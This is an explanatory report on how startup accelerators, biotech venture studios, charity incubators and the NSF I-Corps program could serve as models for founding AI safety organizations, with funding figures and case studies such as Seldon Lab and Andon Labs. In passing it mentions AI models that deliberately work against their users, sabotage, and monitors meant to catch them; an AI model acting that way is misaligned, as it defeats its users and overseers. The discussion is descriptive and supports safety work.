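# Startup, biotech and charity-founding methods as models for new AI safety organizations

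## What a new AI safety organization needs, and three traditions of founding

An AI safety organization is a nonprofit or company whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, testing, tools, policy work or training people. Many founders come from research and have never run an organization, so they borrow methods, mainly from software startup accelerators, biotech firms that build companies around scientific hypotheses, and programs that start charities. Those methods were developed in fields with paying customers, clinical trials or health statistics. An AI safety organization may have nothing comparable, and it is unclear how much of the borrowed methods still works there.

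AI safety organizations vary a good deal. Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI control, meaning ways to get useful work out of a powerful model safely even if the model is working against its users. METR is a nonprofit evaluator that sets tasks for AI models and measures how much they can do without human help. Goodfire is a company that sells tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training program in which fellows spend some months on safety research under experienced mentors.

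The founder of a new AI safety organization has to find an idea, a co-founder, early money, staff, and a way to tell whether the work is good.

Founders have more ideas to choose from than one might expect. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025), the head of AI governance and policy at the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, judged that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them. The gaps included policy advice in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Founders still need a plan for filling a gap, and a new organization is not always the best way to do it. Coefficient Giving advises prospective founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to talk first to people who may already be working on the problem, and offers to consider a new team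 inside an existing organization instead.

A co-founder helps because running the organization involves judging research, hiring, raising money, managing people and explaining the work to outsiders, and few people do all of this well. Researchers also tend to know many other researchers but hardly anyone who would enjoy administrative work such as payroll.

Early funding covers the period before an organization has results to show, and the sums can be small. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, MATS began as a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and the funder's first grant to it, in 2019, was $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. Founders who have not yet set up a legal entity can sometimes receive money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds and administers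 the funds for them.

Staff are expensive because they could work at AI companies instead. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that it wants budgets with salaries high enough to compete for them. It is also hard to know whether the work is any good. The funder warns founders that a nonprofit has no rising revenue to go by, and that success at their goal, preventing a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure.

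### The three traditions

The startup tradition centers on the accelerator, a fixed-length program that takes a batch of young teams that already have an idea, gives them advice and money in return for a small share of each company, and ends with a presentation to funders. Y Combinator, which began in 2005, set the pattern. An incubator starts earlier. It often admits individuals who have neither a co-founder nor a settled idea, and helps them find both. Commercial incubators usually take a share of the resulting company, while charitable ones do not. People use the two words loosely, so a program's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

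Some biotech investors start companies themselves instead of waiting for founders to apply. In this practice, called venture creation, a firm (also known as a venture studio) comes up with the idea for a company, tests it, hires the staff and provides the funding. The best-known example is Flagship Pioneering, which created the vaccine maker Moderna. Its own scientists propose the idea and oversee the first experiments, and the firm then recruits outside managers. Because the firm supplies the idea and the early money, it owns a large part of the company at the start, usually far more than the managers do.

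The charity tradition is the youngest. Charity Entrepreneurship, a London-based program, employs researchers who compare possible charities, pick the most promising few, and then look for people to run them. Choosing an idea through research before recruiting founders is called idea-first founding. Venture creation follows the same order, which makes the biotech and charity traditions more similar than they look. Unlike a biotech company, however, a charity has no owners. A board governs it, and any surplus has to go back into the work.

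| Type of program | Who supplies the idea | Who supplies the founders | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The founders | The founders, who apply as a team | Mostly the founders; the accelerator holds a small share |
| Incubator | The participants, often during the program | Individuals apply and look for a co-founder there | The founders, sometimes with a share for the incubator; nobody, if it is a charity |
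| Venture creation | The firm | The firm, from its own staff and by recruitment | The firm holds a large share at first |
| Idea-first charity program | The program's researchers | The program, which selects and pairs applicants | Nobody; a board governs the charity |

A funder can work idea-first without running a program. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes identifying a critical gap in the field, headhunting a strong founder for a project that would fill it, and helping that person start quickly. The gaps included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient Giving made time for it by closing an open call for proposals that it would have preferred to keep.

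### Equity, grants and market feedback

Ownership matters because it determines what a backer gets for the money. Equity is a share in a company. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for 10% of a startup. If another firm later buys the startup for $50 million, and no new shares have diluted the investor's stake, the investor receives $5 million. If the startup fails, the investor loses only the $1 million. An investor with forty such stakes can still profit when most of them fail, provided that one or two do extremely well, so venture investors can back teams that have very little to show.

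A grantmaker gives money for a stated charitable purpose, usually receives reports on the work, and has no claim on the organization afterward. Like an investor, a grantmaker may accept many failures for the sake of a few great successes, but those successes bring in no money to fund the next grants. The grantmaker still decides whether to renew a grant, and for a nonprofit with a single large funder, that decision can determine whether it survives.

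Safety founders can choose between a nonprofit and a for-profit company, but funding limits the choice. Coefficient Giving mostly funds nonprofits. According to its guidance for founders, it will also consider a public-benefit corporation if the work serves a charitable purpose. The charter of such a company commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Coefficient Giving does not expect to fund other for-profit companies, though it offers to pass good proposals on to investors who care about safety.

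An ordinary company also gets guidance from market feedback, meaning the information and money that reach an organization because users choose to pay for what it makes. If a firm sells software for monitoring AI agents at $1,000 a month, each new subscription is evidence that a customer values the product at $1,000 a month or more, and it also provides $1,000 toward the next month's salaries. If customers cancel, the firm learns that something is wrong while it still has time to change the product, and it can ask those customers why they left. Whether the firm continues depends on these monthly payments, so nobody has to judge whether it deserves to. Investors can also use the payments to assess the firm.

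Market feedback has limits even for a company that sells safety tools. Customers pay for what is useful to them, so a tool may sell well because it saves engineers time while doing little to reduce severe risks. Coefficient Giving similarly tells founders considering a for-profit that revenue will not necessarily track the impact they care about. Research nonprofits mostly lack even this partial feedback.

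### Money and people in 2026

How to found these organizations has become a pressing question because the money available to do it has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, September 2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (work that brings more people into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

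These are commitments, and the money will take longer to spend. The more than $70 million that the funder's staff recommended for Redwood Research covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, covers three. The money is also unevenly distributed, with $160 million going to a single new alignment research organization, Resolution. Still, would-be founders can now get larger grants and faster decisions. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

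The number of people has not grown as fast. Coefficient Giving writes that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress" on its *Project Tailwind* page, which introduces its call for founders of new safety organizations. In its September update, it says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both statements come from recruiting material, which would be expected to describe people as scarce, but the funder has also acted on this belief by paying for headhunting and higher salaries.

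It is less clear whether talent is the only thing in short supply, because a founder can run short of money even when the field has plenty. In the spring 2026 post, the grantmaker largely blames a shortage of grantmakers. With too few people to vet and create projects, money sits in an account for another year. A commenter found this hard to believe and named five established organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each absorb another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that a good organization might have a funding gap because it wants donors other than Coefficient Giving, because its next project falls below the funder's bar for impact per dollar, or because it is waiting in the queue.

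Far larger sums may come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways that wealth could reach charities. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on November 23. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company adds one to three shares for each share given. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

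Little of this money can be donated soon. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable, and it is not known how much of the money will go to AI safety. The company's charitable commitments so far include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. It has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes counts as policy spending. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, cautioned Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

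Coefficient Giving is still planning for the funding wave. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that its chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The funder is responding by spending early, so that organizations have time to hire and plan before the larger sums arrive. On November 30, Reid (2026) gave the same reasoning for the funder's giving to global health in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

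The obvious danger is that this wave of funding depends on share prices. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later. Canelakes estimates that the fall from an early trading price of about $95 took $12 billion off the combined value of the company fund, the employees' pledges and the match. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own informal guess would be higher, if anything. Another suggested that safety funding would matter much less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

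Chen also suspects that older funders such as Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, are heavily exposed to AI. Nonprofits usually protect themselves by having several donors, a lesson many in this field drew from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune in 2022. This protects them less when the donors' fortunes all depend on the same few companies.

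## Y Combinator and the AI safety accelerators modeled on it

A startup accelerator can operate without donors because it owns part of every company it helps. Y Combinator arrived at this model partly by accident. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) traces it to a talk that the entrepreneur Paul Graham gave to a Harvard undergraduate computer club, where students asked how to build a startup. In 2005 Graham and three partners took on eight teams at once over the summer break, including the founders of Reddit. They gave each team roughly the amount of a graduate student's summer stipend and invited experienced founders and investors to speak to them. At the end of the summer, the teams presented their companies to potential investors. Graham wrote in 2012 that the structure had hardly changed since then.

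### How the program works

Founders apply as a team, describing themselves, their idea and their progress in writing and often in a short video. Hallen and colleagues report that top programs were receiving 1,000 to 2,000 applications per batch in the early 2010s. At the accelerators they studied, fewer than a fifth of applicants reached the final interviews, which lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Y Combinator's take about ten. Most of the accelerators in the study then chose by overall impression, without scoring or ranking applicants. A venture capital firm would investigate a company for much longer before investing.

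The batch lasts about three months, and founders spend most of it building the product and talking to users. Y Combinator's partners, many of them former founders, hold office hours, short meetings about whatever is holding a company back. Each team also picks a measure of growth, preferably revenue, and sets a weekly target for it. A startup that earns $1,000 a week and grows by 7% every week will earn about $2,250 a week after twelve weeks. If a team misses its target several weeks in a row, it has an early reason to consider a pivot, which is a change of product, user or plan because a test contradicted an assumption. On Demo Day each team gives a short presentation to investors, and the founders then try to raise their next round of funding.

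### The standard deal and the SAFE

Y Combinator now invests $500,000 in every company it accepts. Nathoo writes in *The Y Combinator Deal* that the program commits the money on the day of acceptance, charges no fees and sets no milestones. Ralston (2020) recalls in *A New Standard Deal* that the program originally gave about $20,000 for 6% of a company.

The money goes in through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). A SAFE lets an investor pay now and receive shares later, when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. This lets founders and investors postpone valuing a company with no product. Most SAFEs include a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money will convert into shares.

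The Safe AI Fund, a small fund run by the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, makes a simple example. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing on the website effectivealtruism.org, gives its terms as $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. Suppose a startup takes this money, and a year later new investors value the company at $20 million. The fund's money converts at the cap, so its share is $100,000 ÷ $10,000,000, or 1%. Without the cap it would have been 0.5%. If the new investors value the company at only $5 million, the SAFE converts at that lower figure and the fund gets 2%. In either case the new investors' purchase then dilutes the fund. If they buy 20% of the company, a 1% stake shrinks to 0.8%. (Some SAFEs set the cap before counting the SAFE money itself, which would make the fund's share 0.99% instead of 1%.)

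Y Combinator invests through two SAFEs. The first pays $125,000 for a fixed 7%, which values the company at about $1.8 million. The second pays $375,000 and has no cap of its own, but a "most favored nation" clause gives it the best terms the company offers any other SAFE investor before the priced round. In Nathoo's example, the founders then sell SAFEs with a $15 million cap, so the $375,000 converts into 2.5% and Y Combinator holds 9.5% before dilution. Y Combinator also has the right to buy more shares in later rounds.

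The Safe AI Fund's money is cheaper for founders than Y Combinator's. Y Combinator pays $500,000 for 9.5% in this example, valuing the company at about $5.3 million, while the fund's cap allows a valuation of up to $10 million. Founders accept Y Combinator's worse price mainly for its advice and for access to its investors and other companies. Ralston's fund offers some of the same help. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises weekly office hours with each startup and help with finding customers and raising the next round. McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, reports that the fund also coaches its companies on applying to Y Combinator.

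### How a few successes pay for many failures

Ten-minute interviews can work for an accelerator because of how its returns are distributed. In a hypothetical batch, 100 companies each receive $500,000, for a total of $50 million, and later funding rounds dilute the accelerator's stake in each company to 5%. The outcomes below are invented, but such lopsided results are normal in startup investing.

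| Outcome | Companies | Value of each company | Accelerator's 5% of each | Total returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Small sale | 15 | $10 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Large sale | 4 | $100 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Enormous success | 1 | $5 billion | $250 million | $250 million |

The accelerator gets back $277.5 million, more than five times what it put in, and 90% of the return comes from one company. Without that company, it would get back $27.5 million and lose almost half its money. Turning that company away would therefore cost as much as backing 500 companies that fail.

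If the 100 teams were nonprofits and the $50 million were grants, even an enormous success would return no money, and the program would have to raise another $50 million for its next batch. It might not even find out which nonprofit had succeeded, because a $5 billion company is easy to identify but people may disagree for years about whether a piece of alignment research mattered. An investor also can't lose more than the stake, whereas a safety project can do harm, for example by publishing a method that makes models more dangerous, and the other 99 projects would not undo that harm.

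Y Combinator admitted its first nonprofit, the medical crowdfunding site Watsi, in 2013. It gave nonprofits a donation and took no shares, so in effect the profitable companies paid for the charitable ones. Y Combinator's *The New Deal* attributes its flexibility to fund nonprofits to having no outside investors of its own as of 2014, although part of its standard investment came from a fund that did have them.

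Nonprofits at Y Combinator went through the same batches as the startups and needed something to count in place of revenue. Watsi raised small donations online for patients who could not afford treatment, and it could track donations and patients funded almost as a shop tracks sales. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that took part in 2015, counted readers who said its advice had changed their career plans. That count shows whether a service is reaching people, but someone still has to judge whether the new careers do more good than the old ones. A useful measure is harder to find for a research laboratory, which could meet a weekly target for experiments or papers without learning anything important.

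### Evidence that accelerators help

Accelerators choose promising companies, so their graduates would probably do well even if the program taught them nothing. A fair test of an accelerator would compare its graduates with companies that looked equally promising but did not take part.

Hallen and colleagues obtained confidential records from three leading American accelerators, covering four batches in 2011 and 2012. Out of more than 3,100 applicants, the accelerators had accepted 45 companies and rejected 217 others late in the process. The directors had found the two groups nearly indistinguishable, and one recalled a meeting of seven and a half hours to decide between them. The researchers estimated each company's chance of getting in from its founders' backgrounds, its web traffic and similar facts, and used that estimate to weight the company in the comparison. An accepted company with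 an estimated 20% chance counted five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and a rejected company with the same chance counted 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). Giving more weight to companies with unexpected results makes the two groups more alike.

By the summer of 2014, the accepted companies in most batches were well ahead of the near misses.

| Batch | Still operating or acquired | Money raised afterward | Web traffic after one year |
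|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator B, 2012 | +26 percentage points | +171% | +917% |
| Accelerator E, 2012 | +32 percentage points | +47% | +705% |
| Accelerator X, 2012 | +35 percentage points | +47% | +88% |
| Accelerator E, 2011 | +21 percentage points | No clear effect | −33% |

Accelerator E's two batches were a year apart, and its directors thought the program had improved in between. Even a well-regarded accelerator may therefore do little for its early batches, and this may apply to AI safety accelerators, which are still young.

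Hallen and colleagues found that the boost to fundraising was larger for teams that included someone who had started a company before. This counts against the explanation that investors treated the accelerator's name as a mark of quality, because founders with a track record, whom investors could already judge, should then have gained least. The researchers also interviewed founders, mentors and directors at eight accelerators, and concluded that founders learned from having many conversations with outsiders in a short time. The comparison with near misses rests on only 45 accepted companies, all from selective programs, and the directors may have noticed things in interviews that are not in any data set. Hallen and colleagues also checked the pattern against public data on eight early accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. At seven of the eight, participants raised their first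 venture capital sooner than similar companies that had not attended an accelerator. This comparison covers only companies that eventually raised venture capital, and the researchers regard it as weaker evidence of cause.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied a larger group of applicants and could separate the effect of the money from that of the teaching. The government program Start-Up Chile gave each of about 100 startups per batch roughly $40,000 and six months in a shared office, and took no equity. From the fourth batch on, about 20 of the 100 also won places in an "entrepreneurship school" through a pitch competition. Those 20 had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and were held accountable for them. They also represented the program at public events.

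The study covered 3,258 applicants in seven batches, of whom 616 took part. Because the program admitted startups by score, the researchers could compare those just above a cutoff with those just below it, where small differences in score were close to luck. The money and desks alone had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Combining them with the school raised average funding from about $37,000 to $112,000 and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 employees over the following years. However, only 59 startups attended the school, and the program advertised their names, so some of the benefit may have come from publicity. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt plans to help new organizations with only small grants and office space.

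Accelerators may also help by getting weak companies to stop. Yu (2020), in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that had not attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money by then. Yu attributes this to founders getting honest feedback sooner and giving up on poor ideas before spending more on them. The higher closure rate seems to conflict with the higher survival rates that Hallen and colleagues found, but the two studies looked at different programs and built their comparison groups differently. An accelerator could also plausibly rescue some companies and lead others to close.

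Newer work supports that reading. Baek and Hegde's *Beyond Demo Day* (2026) studied about 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators, using a method that education researchers use to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' results. It found that most accelerators left companies worse off than if they had not attended. A small number produced large gains, and these also tended to shut down weaker companies faster. Techstars' *Why 60% to 80% of Accelerators Fail Founders* (2026) puts the harmful share at 60 to 80%, though Techstars runs accelerators and has an interest in telling founders that most of its competitors are bad. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accelerators Improve Startup Success Rates?* reports a milder result from another large study. Among 8,580 startups that had passed initial screening at 408 accelerators around the world, those that took part grew more on average. That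 average can be positive even if most programs do harm, provided the best ones do enough good.

So a new accelerator can't assume it will help just because it copies Y Combinator's schedule. The studies measured funding, staff, web traffic and survival, but not whether a company did anything useful for the public.

### Seldon Lab

Seldon Lab in San Francisco follows the pattern closely. A public-benefit corporation, Seldon Labs, runs the program for startups working on AI security and assurance (checking that AI systems behave as they should). Its founders are Finn Metz, who has worked in venture capital, and Esben Kran, who co-founded the AI safety research group Apart Research. They invest in each team at the start and help it choose a problem, set up its governance and find its first customers. One of their advisers is Eric Ries, whose book *The Lean Startup* popularized validated learning,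 which means testing a plan's riskiest assumptions on real users before building more.

Seldon Lab's first batch included Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, Lucid Computing, which works on verifying how AI chips are used, and Workshop Labs, which builds personal AI models. The batch's companies together raised more than $10 million and had Anthropic and xAI as customers. The second batch ran from January 2026 until its Demo Day on April 16, which had six teams and Ralston as the keynote guest. Seldon Lab named four of the teams: 0labs, Weavemind, Gutenberg and Luthien Research. Projects in the second batch included automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new approaches to AI control and cheap methods for observing what AI systems do.

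Seldon also raised money for its second batch in an unusual way, by selling a SAFE in Seldon Labs itself on Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The investment pays off only if the companies succeed commercially, and any returns go to the backer's Manifund balance, where they can support other projects. Seldon had also received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder.

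It is hard to tell how much of the first batch's success Seldon caused. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie raised this question on the fundraising page, Kran replied that Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, and that Workshop Labs had reported its funding round would not have succeeded without the program. Kran also said Seldon had helped companies reincorporate as public-benefit corporations, hire staff and move to more workable business models, and had blocked a "predatory investor" who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

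These claims are more specific than those many programs make, but they come from the program's co-founder. The $565,000 is less than 6% of the money the companies raised. Andon Labs had also been through Y Combinator two years before Seldon's second batch, and it had early revenue. With so few companies, and no applicants who narrowly missed admission to compare them with, nobody can yet say which side of Baek and Hegde's divide Seldon falls on. Kran conceded that the program had changed the companies' strategic direction less than it might have, because the founders already held strong and mostly good opinions.

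### Andon Labs at Y Combinator

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson described the company's time in the winter 2024 batch in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, a blog post published the following January. He writes that the first idea failed, but that three weeks after changing course the company had revenue from safety evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. This revenue made fundraising easy. The founders had found a customer they liked and could build things for, mostly through introductions from people in AI safety, though Petersson admits they had not really found a new idea. The second big customer came through the Y Combinator network.

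Some of Y Combinator's standard advice worked poorly in this market. The program tells founders to "make something people want," launch early and improve the product as users respond. Petersson thought this was hard to follow when the most serious dangers come from AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody has experienced the problem. Most of the company's customers were researchers, and the only ones with money worked for AI companies or governments. Y Combinator prefers 100 devoted users to a million indifferent ones, but it assumes that a company with 100 can later find many more. Petersson's solution was to follow another piece of Y Combinator advice and charge more, since buyers of safety evaluations often had no other supplier.

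Petersson also defends ambition, describing a founder's impact as magnitude multiplied by direction and arguing that people in AI safety worry so much about direction that they build things too small to matter. Petersson acknowledges that growth has drawbacks, including hiring people who care less about the mission and giving votes to investors who put profit first, but suspected that the people who have done the most good put magnitude first. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that this looks only at people who turned out well, and that those who did the most harm had probably cared about magnitude even more. Another thought the trade-off was overrated, because a founder's choice of what to build settles most of the question before any investor has a vote.

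Andon has since expanded beyond selling evaluations. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* now describes a team of eight that launches "autonomous organizations," businesses that AI agents run without human supervision, and studies how to control them. The first was a vending machine in Anthropic's office. One can see this as a safety company testing control methods in the real world, where failures do little harm and are easy to observe. But AI developers can also learn from these experiments how to make agents better at running businesses, and outsiders can't easily tell which use matters more.

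### Does selling safety tools do good?

Founders disagree about what makes an AI startup good for safety, and some keep changing their minds. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Thibodeau (2025) described going back and forth for three years while trying to design a company that would help. People had told Thibodeau that an evaluation company only does AI developers' work for them and makes them look responsible, that work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) misses the central problem, and that automating safety research amounts to making AI more capable. Thibodeau found few areas other than evaluations and cybersecurity where important safety work had a large enough market. Thibodeau did not reach a verdict and asked readers for their views.

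In the replies, one commenter thought that almost any startup does some good if sensible people run it and it does not speed up the most dangerous work. But the commenter noted that people in AI safety expect very powerful AI sooner than most investors do, so if they look for a profitable idea that others have missed, they are likely to end up building very powerful AI. The same commenter thought it much harder to contribute substantially to safety than to avoid harm. Another argued that every general-purpose frontier AI company founded by safety-minded people had made matters worse, and a third couldn't see who would buy safety products.

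*The case for AGI safety products*, by a member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives a fuller argument in favor. Apollo published it while changing from a sponsored nonprofit project into a public-benefit corporation. The argument works only if products that solve today's problems also help with the more dangerous systems to come. Monitoring software is the author's best example. A business buys it to stop a coding agent from leaking data or deleting files, and the company that makes it learns how to catch agents that deliberately work against their users. Better access controls likewise protect against human intruders and misaligned models. The author also counts Goodfire's interpretability tools among the promising products, but excludes most theoretical research and most governance work, because market feedback would harm that work by pushing organizations toward whatever sells.

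Landes and Mawby (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that a research nonprofit can survive for years by persuading grantmakers that its work matters, even if nobody uses the results, while a company soon finds out if nobody buys its product. They add that founders with many possible investors depend less on the opinions of a few funders. Both helped run an incubator program at BlueDot Impact, which offers AI safety courses, and Mawby was starting a safety company, so they were defending a choice they had already made. Their claim that companies discover failure sooner is fairly convincing, and Yu's findings on earlier closures are consistent with it. But sales are a less reliable sign of safety than of demand, since a company can sell more without reducing severe risks.

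The *AGI safety products* essay blames customers more than investors when safety startups drift toward ordinary security products, though critics often blame investors. A company that sells safety evaluations to AI developers may find that they also want capability tests and training environments for agents, and will pay more for them. If there are too few developers to sell to, the company may start making products for ordinary businesses that have little bearing on severe risks. The essay calls this getting "pulled sideways" and warns that founders can nearly always find a reason why the more profitable step will help safety in the end.

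Investors add to the pull even if they never give instructions. Suppose a company sells evaluations to five AI developers for $500,000 a year each. Its revenue is $2.5 million, and at ten times revenue the company is worth $25 million. This revenue could support a small, useful team for years, but a 5% stake is worth only $1.25 million, and the investor in the earlier example needed $250 million from one company. To return that much, the company would have to sell to thousands of ordinary businesses, whose main concerns are leaked data and hijacked chatbots. Ralston's fund accepts a wide range of products from the outset, and its wish list includes interpretability tools, information security, disinformation detection and software for trade negotiations.

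Seldon lists the same danger among the most likely ways its second batch could fail. Companies would drift away from the critical problems, leaving the program with competent teams making less important security tools. Reincorporating as a public-benefit corporation gives directors legal room to put the mission first, but it does not make them do so. A commenter on the *AGI safety products* essay thought it sensible for founders to drift at first, building whatever sells and returning to safety later with more money and staff. This could work, but by then the company will have customers, employees and investors who joined for the first product.

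Another objection applies even to companies that never drift. A commenter on Landes and Mawby's post argued that unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI's spread, so a tool that makes models more dependable also helps companies deploy them faster. One reply was that AI companies are racing for money and national security, and would not slow down much for lack of safety tools. The objection is strongest against products that only fix everyday errors, and weaker against a monitor that also catches rare, deliberate sabotage, provided the monitor still works on later, more capable models.

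The Apollo author thought monitoring was the most promising case but wrote that nobody had yet verified this in practice. The essay therefore suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before founders commit to a legal form. The money would convert into shares if the research made a good product and would otherwise count as a donation. The author names Seldon and 5050, a program for scientists run by the venture firm Fifty Years, among the few that come close to offering this.

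## The NSF I-Corps program: customer interviews for scientists

The US government already pays academic scientists for a shorter version of the exploration period that the Apollo essay proposes. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, launched the Innovation Corps, or I-Corps, in 2011. Teams of researchers interview possible customers for several weeks before deciding whether to start a company around their invention. Like these researchers, many AI safety founders know the technical problem well but know much less about who would use a solution.

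Steve Blank, an entrepreneur and investor, helped design the program around customer discovery, in which founders leave the office and ask potential users and buyers about their problems. Eric Ries, the Seldon Lab adviser, combined Blank's ideas with principles from Toyota's factories into a method he called lean startup, which aims for validated learning.

### Hypotheses, minimum viable products and pivots

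In the lean startup method, founders treat a business plan as a list of guesses and rewrite each one as a hypothesis that evidence could disprove. Almost no interview could disprove "Hospitals need better scheduling," so a founder might instead write "At least half of the ward managers we interview spend five hours a week repairing the schedule," which interviews could easily show to be false.

To test a hypothesis, founders often need to show people something. Eisenmann, Ries and Dillard (2012), in *Hypothesis-Driven Entrepreneurship*, define a minimum viable product as the smallest set of features or activities that can rigorously test an idea. It may involve no software, because founders can do by hand what a program would later do. If it is a real product, it will be rough. Stanford eCorner's *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009) summarizes a talk in which Ries warned most founders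 to expect something about an eighth as robust as they would like.

Ries describes the work as a build-measure-learn loop. Founders build a minimum viable product, measure what users do with it, learn whether the hypothesis holds, and begin again. They plan the loop in reverse, deciding what they need to learn, then what measurement would show it, then what to build. After each test they continue, stop or pivot, as Andon Labs did.

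This method does not require paying customers. Lean Startup Co.'s *Lean Startup Method 101* gives Ries's definition of a startup as a human institution that creates a new product or service under extreme uncertainty, and counts co-workers among the possible customers. A nonprofit that makes free tools for safety researchers therefore fits the definition, although it has no purchases as evidence of demand.

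### Seven weeks and 100 interviews

An I-Corps team has three to five members, whose roles NSF defines in *National I-Corps Teams applicants*. The technical lead is usually the professor who invented the technology, or a postdoctoral researcher who knows it deeply. The entrepreneurial lead, typically a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, runs the team and is committed to bringing the technology to market. The industry mentor has business experience and comes from outside the research group.

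Applicants submit a project summary and interview with program staff, who decide whether they are ready. Teams must apply through a university, so an independent AI safety nonprofit could not enter on its own. Teams also usually need a recent NSF research grant, though researchers without one can qualify through a regional version of the program. NSF awards each team up to $50,000 for stipends and the costs of finding and visiting customers, and takes no shares.

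The program now lasts seven weeks, and each team must complete at least 100 interviews, or about 14 a week. Everyone on the team, including the mentor, has to attend every session.

Leatherbee and Katila (2020), in *The lean startup method*, describe the routine when the course ran for eight weeks. Before the course began, each team wrote its first hypotheses in a business model canvas, a one-page chart with nine boxes for topics such as customers, costs, partners and sources of revenue. Each week the team interviewed about ten people, recorded their answers on a shared online platform, and marked which hypotheses the interviews had confirmed or contradicted. One interview could test several hypotheses, but settling any of them took more than one interview. Each team then presented its progress to the instructors and about a dozen other teams, who criticized it. The interviews alone took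 20 to 30 hours a week.

At the end, the teams present what they learned and decide whether to go on. About 55% of the teams in the study had incorporated a company within six months, though roughly a fifth of all teams had formed theirs before the program started. Some scientists who don't start a company will have avoided years of work on something nobody wanted, but others may have given up on a good idea.

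### What 152 teams did with their interviews

Teams had to log their work every week, so Leatherbee and Katila could follow 152 of them through the program and see the order in which things tended to happen. In an average week, a team held ten interviews, wrote three or four new hypotheses and settled three assumptions, either rejecting them or accepting them as facts.

Teams that held more interviews one week settled more assumptions the next. They also came up with more new hypotheses, so the interviews did more than confirm their existing beliefs. The effects were modest. In the simplest statistical model, ten extra interviews, which would double a normal week's total, were associated with about 13% more settled assumptions and 4% more new hypotheses. Writing more hypotheses did not lead teams to interview more people. The researchers suggest that a few sharp hypotheses may be easier to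 test than a long list of vague ones.

Teams that included someone with an MBA wrote fewer hypotheses and were slower to settle them, perhaps because business schools teach people to analyze a market before acting. But when these teams did hold interviews, they learned more from each one. This finding is based on only about 21 teams, 14% of the total.

All of the teams took the course, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. The study also counted an assumption as settled when the team believed it was, and Leatherbee and Katila acknowledge they could not tell whether what the teams learned was true or valuable. Teams that did more interviews and wrote more hypotheses were more likely to have founded a company and hired people 18 months later, but the most determined teams could easily have done more of everything. Founding a company is also an odd measure of success for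 a program that should persuade some people not to start one.

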